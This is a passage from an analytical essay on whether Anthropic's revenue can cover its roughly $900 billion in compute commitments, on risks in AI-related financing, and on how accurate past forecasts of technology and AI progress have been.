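How fast Anthropic's revenue has to grow depends on when its compute commitments are due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, which is 17 quarters after the latest accounts.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's computing bill also covers training, so it does not give a true gross margin, but the commitments cover training too. In the third quarter the company spent $9.9 billion on computing, or 58% of revenue, which left a margin of 42%. If m is that margin, the revenue needed to support the commitments is

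commitments / (1 − m) = $451.6 billion / 0.58 ≈ $780 billion.

If revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter and grows by the same factor q each quarter, then

17 × (q + q² + … + q¹⁷) = 780,

which gives q ≈ 1.10, or growth of about 48% a year. By the end of 2030 Anthropic would be earning about $90 billion a quarter. That is $360 billion a year, more than Microsoft's entire revenue in its 2025 financial year.

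The required growth depends on the margin. Anthropic's costs other than computing, leaving out share-based pay and the donation charges, took about 27% of revenue in the third quarter. If the company gave up all profit and spent the remaining 73% on computing, growth of 36% a year would be enough. A 60% margin would require 68%. The calculation assumes that Anthropic signs no further contracts. If the payments outside the stated total all came due before 2031, the required growth at a 42% margin would rise from 48% to about 65%.

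Growth in electricity demand fell by more than half after 1973. If Anthropic's growth halved from 48% to 24% a year, its revenue to the end of 2030 would total about $485 billion, and the 58% share would leave it about $170 billion short. It could probably survive that, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

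Revenue rarely grows at a steady rate, however, and Anthropic's is currently growing much faster than 48% a year. The speed at which that growth fades matters more than today's rate:

| Growth in revenue | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Computing it supports at 58% | Compared with commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% a year | $780 billion | $452 billion | Just enough |
| 24% a year | $485 billion | $281 billion | $170 billion short |
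| 47% a quarter, halving every year | $1,550 billion | $899 billion | $447 billion spare |
| 47% a quarter, halving every quarter | $435 billion | $252 billion | $200 billion short |

In the last case, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $26 billion a quarter, and its total revenue would be less than its commitments alone. Its quarterly growth has just fallen by two-thirds, faster than on either path in the table where growth fades, but one quarter is not enough to show which path it is on.

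Anthropic's computing bills look harder to cover over the next 12 months than over the full period. It owes $70.7 billion by the end of September 2027, and needs about $122 billion in revenue by then to keep computing costs at 58% of revenue. Revenue would have to grow 25% every quarter, roughly half the latest rate. If it grew only about 12% a quarter, the company would be about $18 billion short, which it could pay from its reserves.

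Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecast, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. Utilities in the early 1970s were less cautious and mostly assumed that past growth would continue. But a 10th percentile is only as reliable as the forecast, and Amodei also said that demand is hard to predict. Competition also gives each developer a reason to order more computing power, because one that orders too little risks losing customers to a rival.

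### The cloud companies and their lenders

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for all of 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, more than double the $325 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned for 2025. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion and blamed late deliveries from suppliers, not a lack of customers.

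If equipment costing $730 billion lasts five years, it costs $146 billion a year. If that were the only direct cost, the companies would need about $290 billion of revenue a year to make a gross margin of 50%. Some of the spending is on warehouses, advertising systems and ordinary cloud services, so AI products do not have to bring in all of that revenue. But the calculation covers only one year's spending, and the companies plan to spend heavily in 2027 as well.

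The cloud companies' order backlogs are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. Anthropic has promised to spend $276 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which count it as future business. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic. If Anthropic's customers buy less than it expects, the shortfall could appear in all four companies' accounts. Citing both Anthropic's orders and the backlogs as signs of demand counts part of that demand twice.

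The cloud companies at first paid for construction from their own cash, but later turned to investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in June that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, according to Veiga's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). The Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. It estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

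The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. For example, a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, much of the loss could fall on Broadcom, whose own business depends on further orders for AI chips.

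The Bank also thinks that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world. High rates made delays in building reactors more expensive, and they would do the same for data centres. The AI boom could therefore raise its own costs, which reactor building was too small to do.

### How many people and companies use AI?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used it daily at work in the third quarter, and that 53% used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

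These figures look low beside a twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue. One reason is that surveys count users, while revenue also depends on how much each user spends. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than an employee who asks a few questions, so spending can rise sharply at a few companies while most barely use AI.

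That leaves plenty of room for growth, because three-quarters of American businesses have not started. It also makes the revenue fragile. If a few hundred large customers decided that their agents cost more than they saved, AI developers could quickly lose revenue, even if the number of users kept rising. Customers already have some power over prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

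### The case for slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the steps that follow, in which companies build products with those methods, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws change more slowly. Better methods can arrive every few months without speeding up these later steps.

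They rely partly on the history of electric motors. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This took about 40 years, and it required workers to learn new skills and managers to organise production differently.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect however capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working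 hours.

Their critics reply that electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, whereas AI reaches people through phones, office software and cloud accounts they already have. Google spread AI quickly by adding AI answers to a search engine that people used every day. But *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that these answers helped slow the growth of Google's search advertising, and that Alphabet's shares then fell 13%, their worst day on record.

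Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this, because they think the slow part comes after people first try a product. A more serious challenge to their argument is that a good enough AI agent could do much of the adapting itself, by learning a company's systems as a new employee does. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. But an agent cannot give itself legal permission to treat patients, and it may take years to earn the trust of managers who would be responsible for its mistakes.

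The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor more on profits than on spending. Revenue rose twelvefold within a year, which is fast by historical standards, but the share of companies that see a benefit in their profits has not changed. Companies will pay for promising tools for a while without a return, as many did with early computers. However, Anthropic's payments continue for 19 years, so its customers will need to see the benefit much sooner than the 40 years that factories took.

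### A crash and a loss of funding are different things

If investors lose confidence, share prices could crash while AI keeps improving. Technology shares on the American Nasdaq exchange fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but the number of internet users kept growing and new owners used the cables that the bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips would be of less lasting use to new owners, because they become outdated within a few years.

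November 2026 was a small test of whether investors would keep funding AI in a falling market. AI shares sold off after voters backed limits on data centres, and the Nasdaq index fell to at least 10% below its recent peak (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value that week. Investors were still willing to fund a leading developer, though a longer slump might change that.

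Funding could also fall without a crash. On 14 September, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. The largest buyers of chips might therefore please shareholders by building less.

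Lower spending would slow the growth of AI's abilities but probably not stop it. The computing power used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year and methods are improving perhaps threefold, so effective computing power is growing about 15-fold a year. Under scaling laws, progress depends on the factor by which inputs grow, so growth rates can fairly be compared by their logarithms. If effective computing power grew only 4.5-fold a year, for example, progress would run at ln 4.5 / ln 15, or 56%, of the present pace.

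| What happens to spending | Growth in computing power | Gain from methods | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 100% |
| Stays flat, but chips improve | 1.5 times | 3 times | 56% |
| Developers add no more computing power | None | 3 times | 41% |
| The same, and research slows by half | None | 1.7 times | 20% |

The last row may be the most realistic outcome of a severe collapse, because developers would lay off researchers and have fewer chips for experiments. The threefold gain from better methods is also uncertain. Still, AI would keep improving in every row, whereas the end of the space race left the United States unable to send anyone to the Moon for half a century.

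A glut of computing could help some researchers. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter because capacity was scarce. If demand fell short, owners of idle data centres would have to cut their prices, and a developer with few long contracts could rent a lot of computing power cheaply. Developers with the largest commitments would still have to pay the old prices.

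Slower progress would also give developers longer to recover the cost of each model. If every developer had less money to train replacements, existing models would stay competitive for longer and developers would spend less to keep their customers. An AI company could then become profitable with much slower growth, unless it had already promised the money it would save to its suppliers.

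## How accurate have forecasts of technology, and of AI, been?

Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $900 billion based on a forecast. Nuclear power, fusion and space settlement show that experts can be badly wrong about a technology, but they don't show how often, because people cite them for their failed forecasts. To find the share of forecasts that come true, or the base rate, we need lists of forecasts that people wrote before they knew the outcomes.

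### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright later graded them. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were.

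Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communication: cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The four worst-rated were two forecasts of human hibernation, one of a cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and one of nuclear explosives for mining and power. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener expected utilities to build fast-breeder reactors widely in the 1980s and 1990s. AI resembles the successes more than the failures, which is a slight reason to trust forecasts about it. But eight forecasts from the top and bottom of a list are weak evidence about whole fields.

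Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their first list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each of the 100 innovations on the first list was more likely than that, but fewer than half of those came true.

The 45% figure has two weaknesses as a base rate. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so we cannot tell whether Kahn and Wiener had chosen easy or hard ones. The figure also counts the middle rating, "not yet", as a failure, so a technology that arrived in 2005 would have failed just as hibernation did. Some of the other 55% of forecasts were wrong only about the date.

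### Why graders disagree

Individual futurists have scored much worse than Kahn and Wiener, at least with a strict grader. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting ever faster progress, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. That figure includes 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct" because they missed by only a year or two. An independent grader who checked the list offered in support of the claim scored it at 7%. The same grader gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found very little right among the forecasts by Gerard O'Neill that had come due.

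Counting near misses on dates as correct explains little of the gap between 86% and 7%, because only 12 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (8%) were near misses. Most of the gap probably comes from how literally each grader read the vague predictions. Albright's experts also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they agreed most on plainly worded ones, such as the forecast of satellite broadcasting.

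A forecaster's score also depends on how ambitious the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% from the strict grader, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 50%, but he had made more ambitious forecasts about his own industry. A sceptic can therefore build an excellent record by predicting that little will change, but that record is almost no help in predicting when something will change.

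The strict grader found that forecasters who knew a subject in depth did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, although he had picked the better forecasters from memory. Kurzweil's forecast of human lifespans shows how relying on one big idea can lead to mistakes. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. He had overstated even the existing trend, since life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

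### Why people remember the failures

Hardly anyone now thinks of business computers as a forecast that came true, because they have become ordinary. Fusion power and Moon bases are still missing, so people remember who promised them. Suppose that 45% of bold forecasts come true, as on Albright's count, and that people are four times as likely to remember a failure as a success. The share of successes among the forecasts they remember is then

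0.45 / (0.45 + 4 × 0.55) ≈ 17%.

The factor of four is invented, but it shows how someone who relies on memory could believe that five in six forecasts fail when just over half do. Believers instead remember the experts who dismissed technologies that later succeeded, as energy forecasters dismissed solar power.

Public forecasts are also a biased sample of what people expect. *2025 in AI predictions* collected named people's predictions for that year and found that they mostly overestimated AI's abilities. It points out that people who make notable short-term predictions about AI are more likely than others to expect impressive results.

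*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) concludes from earlier research that short-term technology forecasts are generally more accurate than long-term ones, that quantitative forecasts beat qualitative ones, and that AI forecasts based on a model beat those based on intuition. These are only tendencies, since the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s were quantitative and still missed by a factor of ten.

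### AI's early promises

Several famous early forecasts about AI also failed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched the field. Its organisers had proposed that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although Minsky later disputed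 the quotation.

The boldest promises of that period are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. In 1972 the researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most thought something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Their forecast of 2022 or later looks much better today than Minsky's.

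The 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed came from 62 experts and 33 non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts. The two groups' forecasts had almost the same spread, which suggests that the experts were not using special knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

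Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might contain the same errors. The comparison is limited evidence because 15 is a small number and a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, which excludes, for example, a forecast made in 1995 for 2040.

Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI in 1970 or 2010 got that kind of feedback, but people who forecast AI systems' test scores a year ahead do.

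### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 specific milestones, and she published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers seven years later and found them impressively balanced, with six milestones guessed too early and six too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only result outside the range they had been 90% sure of was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best human players.

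Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also forecast 2027 for a poker milestone that an AI system had already passed in 2019.

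Alexander suspects that many respondents in both years chose a number that sounded reasonable, such as three years for easy tasks and 50 for hard ones. If people always say six years, they will be right only when the event happens to be six years away. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date for a milestone slipped by three years. That is about half the slip that would occur if forecasters always gave the same number of years, and much less than the slip for fusion, whose forecast dates moved back by more than a year per year.

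The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks were hard. For the milestones in the 2022 survey, the order they expected correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. In 2016 they thought a machine would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and that AI would not prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066. Machines still could not fold laundry that well in 2023, but AI was proving such theorems by 2026.

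Forecasts of human-level AI were wrong in the same direction as forecasts of the milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that after 2016 the dates in most surveys moved later, to between 2040 and 2070. This shift came just before the fastest progress in the field's history.

### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

Experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) also underestimated AI progress in forecasts they made in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded their forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology,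 so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

By 2025 people who followed AI closely no longer underestimated its progress, at least on tests. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI compared their answers with the outcome. The last column shows the actual change in each measure as a percentage of the change the median respondent expected, so a figure above 100% means that respondents expected too little.

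| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
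| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were somewhat easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised those scores to 24% and 71.7% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast was somewhat harder, because the starting figure was several months old. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

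The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they still underestimated sales by almost half. OpenAI raised its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to high from medium, which the respondents had given only a 30% chance. Their one large overestimate was about public opinion.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected them later. A good one-year record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI. A person can forecast the scores correctly and still doubt that the tests measure what matters.

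### Code and paid work

In March 2025 Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September 2025 it was not. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The company may have passed 90% before that month, so at Anthropic the forecast came true at most a year late.

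A year is a long delay for a six-month forecast, because the change took up to three times as long as Amodei's upper limit. Anthropic is also the most favourable place to test the claim, because its engineers know the models well and can use them before anyone else. If Amodei meant programmers everywhere, we cannot conclude from one company's figure that the forecast has come true even now.

A share of code is also different from a share of work. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI does 90% of the coding, it frees 27% of the engineer's time. The forecast could be right and most of the job would remain, although AI now does some of the other tasks too.

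The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whole jobs. It tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while the best models that year fixed 81% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who had treated SWE-bench Verified as a measure of paid work would have expected far too much of AI agents.

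The 2.5% score correctly described what AI could do in 2025, but a sceptic who used it to forecast the following year would also have been wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the score of 13 months earlier. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

Agents still fail on almost 59% of the projects, and a client who cannot tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all. Suppose a project costs $1,000 from a freelancer, $20 from an agent and $100 to check, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails. The average cost is then 20 + 100 + 0.587 × 1,000 = $707, which is 29% less than hiring the freelancer straight away. If the agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, the average would be $1,095, more than the freelancer alone. An agent can therefore become worth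 paying for while it still fails on most projects.

### Who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it helps describe how the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

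Hardly anyone had forecast this for 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In November 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median date of December 2059 for a proof by anyone, on its page for isinlor's question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) asked 339 experts about the whole set of prize problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

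A small play-money market on the Riemann hypothesis came closer than most. In February 2026 its traders put the chance of a proof by 2028 at about 25%, and thought people and AI working together were most likely to find it (*Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*). Greg Brockman of OpenAI had suggested that AI might prove it in two to five years. A trader on another market mocked this and put the chance of OpenAI proving it within five years below one in a thousand.

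Forecasters had plenty of warning by the autumn. OpenAI's models settled a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May, solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September, and produced 706 significant results that the company released together in October. Claude had earlier worked on the Riemann hypothesis. It quickly gave up on a full proof but raised the share of zeros known to lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*.

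Even so, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. That was already well above the base rate. Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the first 25 years of the prize, or about 4% a year and 1% a quarter. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one result does not prove the superforecasters wrong. But nearly all the forecasts erred in the same direction, and those that gave a date for this problem were off by decades.

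The Metaculus forecast for when AI will solve a Millennium problem entirely by itself barely moved before the breakthroughs. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) put the date at June 2035 in November 2025 and at December 2035 in June 2026. The question had only about 20 forecasters, and Alpöge's proof has not yet met its criteria, which require the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

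In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which needs only enough work and money, from progress by "insight", which depends on an idea nobody has had yet. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. They thought people could forecast grind quite well, but that estimates for insight needed much wider margins. AI may be turning some problems of insight into grind, because a company can now pay for an enormous number of attempts. Wide margins were still good advice, because an unpredictable idea can come early as well as late.

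AI may not explain the whole surprise. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, forecasters misjudged both how close people were to a proof and how good AI had become.

### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and he has graded them every year since. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that car and technology executives made by 2017. Eighteen of them had deadlines in or before 2025, and none had come true by the start of 2026.

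Brooks has done much better than the executives. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of already published research. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea what the new thing would be. His errors about robots were mostly too optimistic. For example, he thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but no laboratory had done so.

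Brooks's record looks stronger than it is for two reasons. First, many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and these stay correct as long as it doesn't happen. Second, he judges his own predictions. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, was running a service in San Francisco that he concedes looks and feels like this. He does not count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He has good evidence that the cars need this help. During a power cut in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked staff what to do at dead traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But passengers might well consider the service driverless, and by that standard his forecast was eight years out.

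Brooks thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype and deployment all move at the same speed. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* made a similar point about autonomous vehicles, comparing AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. The capabilities improve quickly, but deployment is slow because a taxi company has to win approval city by city.

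Brooks's record is good evidence against optimistic dates for robots and for services on public streets. It is much weaker evidence about mathematics or programming, because his 2018 list gave no dates for AI proving theorems or writing software.

### Which AI claims have run early, and which late?

| Claim | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 (survey in 2016), 2037 (survey in 2022) | By 2026, about 40 and 11 years early |
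| AI companies' revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Scores on five AI tests at the end of 2025 | Various | Two about right, two too low, one too high |
| AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Up to a year late at Anthropic, unproven elsewhere |
| A machine folds laundry as well as the best humans | About 2021 | Late |
| Executives' self-driving car forecasts due by 2025 | 18 forecasts | None came true by the start of 2026 |
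| A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Wrong by decades |

Since 2022, AI has tended to reach capabilities earlier than forecast when the task is digital and a computer can check the answer, as with code and formal proofs. Developers can train a model on such tasks by letting it try repeatedly. Robots and self-driving vehicles have tended to reach capabilities later than claimed. A robot has to practise in the physical world or in an imperfect simulation of it, and its mistakes can injure people.

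Forecasts of AI adoption have been both too low and too high. Sales of AI software grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected, because a company can start paying for software immediately. Self-driving taxis took longer to roll out than their makers promised, because they needed vehicles, permits and support staff in every new city. Knowing only that AI was improving quickly would not have been enough to predict both results.

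Forecasts have most often been wrong about dates, with some too early and others too late. The pioneers of the 1950s to 1970s expected human-level machines far too soon, and Amodei expected one change in programming somewhat too soon. The researchers of 2022 and nearly everyone who put a date on the Riemann hypothesis predicted dates that were too late. A sceptic can fairly use this record to argue for wide margins around any date for AGI, but the margins have to be wide on both the early and late sides.

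## When is it sound to dismiss AI forecasts because similar ones failed?

Some sceptics see no need to study chips, data or revenue before rejecting forecasts about AI. They argue that forecasts of a transformed world have nearly always failed, and that this is reason enough to reject the new ones. Putting wide margins around a date does not answer this objection. Many people dismiss new dates for fusion power in the same way, and so far they have been right. The method is quick and sometimes the best one available, so it is useful to know when we can trust it.

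### The case for ignoring the details

A writer on the forum LessWrong who goes by taw recommended judging superhuman AI by the outside view, which means estimating something's chances from how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. The inside view instead works from the details of the case itself. Taw placed the "singularity", a transformation of the world by superhuman AI, in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that this class was huge and had a "consistent 0% success rate". Taw also challenged readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI looked likely, and doubted that they would.

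Psychologists' studies of planning lend the argument some support. In one experiment, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only had to name a finishing date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to complete an essay ten days before the deadline and completed it one day before. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they usually finished one day before the deadline, but they had not based their forecast on that experience.

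If detailed reasoning does this badly on essays and shopping, it is fair to ask why it should do better on superintelligence.

Taw's figure of 0% has much weaker support than the experimental results, because taw had no list of cases to count. The closest thing to such a list is Albright's grading of 100 forecasts from 1967, which found a success rate of about 45%. Even an unbroken run of failures does not justify a probability of zero. A common rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at 1/(n + 2), which is about 5% after twenty failures and about 1% after a hundred. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that we knew nothing beforehand, but it does allow for something to happen for the first time.

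### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepted the experiments but rejected taw's use of them. A student's next essay resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other, and the same habits and distractions affect them all, so a forecaster can sensibly predict the average without further analysis. Religious prophecies and self-improving software do not resemble each other that closely. Yudkowsky later stated a general rule that when a new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

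Yudkowsky also objected that people can pick whichever reference class gives the answer they want, which he called "reference class tennis". Taw had put AI forecasts in a class with failed prophecies. To show how easy it is to choose a different class, Yudkowsky grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. In that class, anyone who expected things to carry on as before would have been wrong. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class they chose.

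One reader replied that the difference is a matter of degree, because even the student has to decide which past essays count and whether this year is like the others. That seems right, so the rule can't cleanly separate sound uses of the outside view from unsound ones. By the same rule, though, the outside view is still far safer for an essay than for AGI.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, and admitted that this supports only weak, vague predictions. We might be able to predict this way that AI will eventually improve itself, but not when. Dates can move a long way when people reason mainly from the details. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the estimates of Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster. In 2018 his estimates implied AGI in about 2070. By early 2020 the date was about 2050, by November 2020 it was about 2030,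 and it later moved to 2027. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions from his other answers, and he had good reason to change his mind in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. But a method whose answer can move by 40 years in less than three years is not yet precise enough to rule out much.

### An outside view that favours AI

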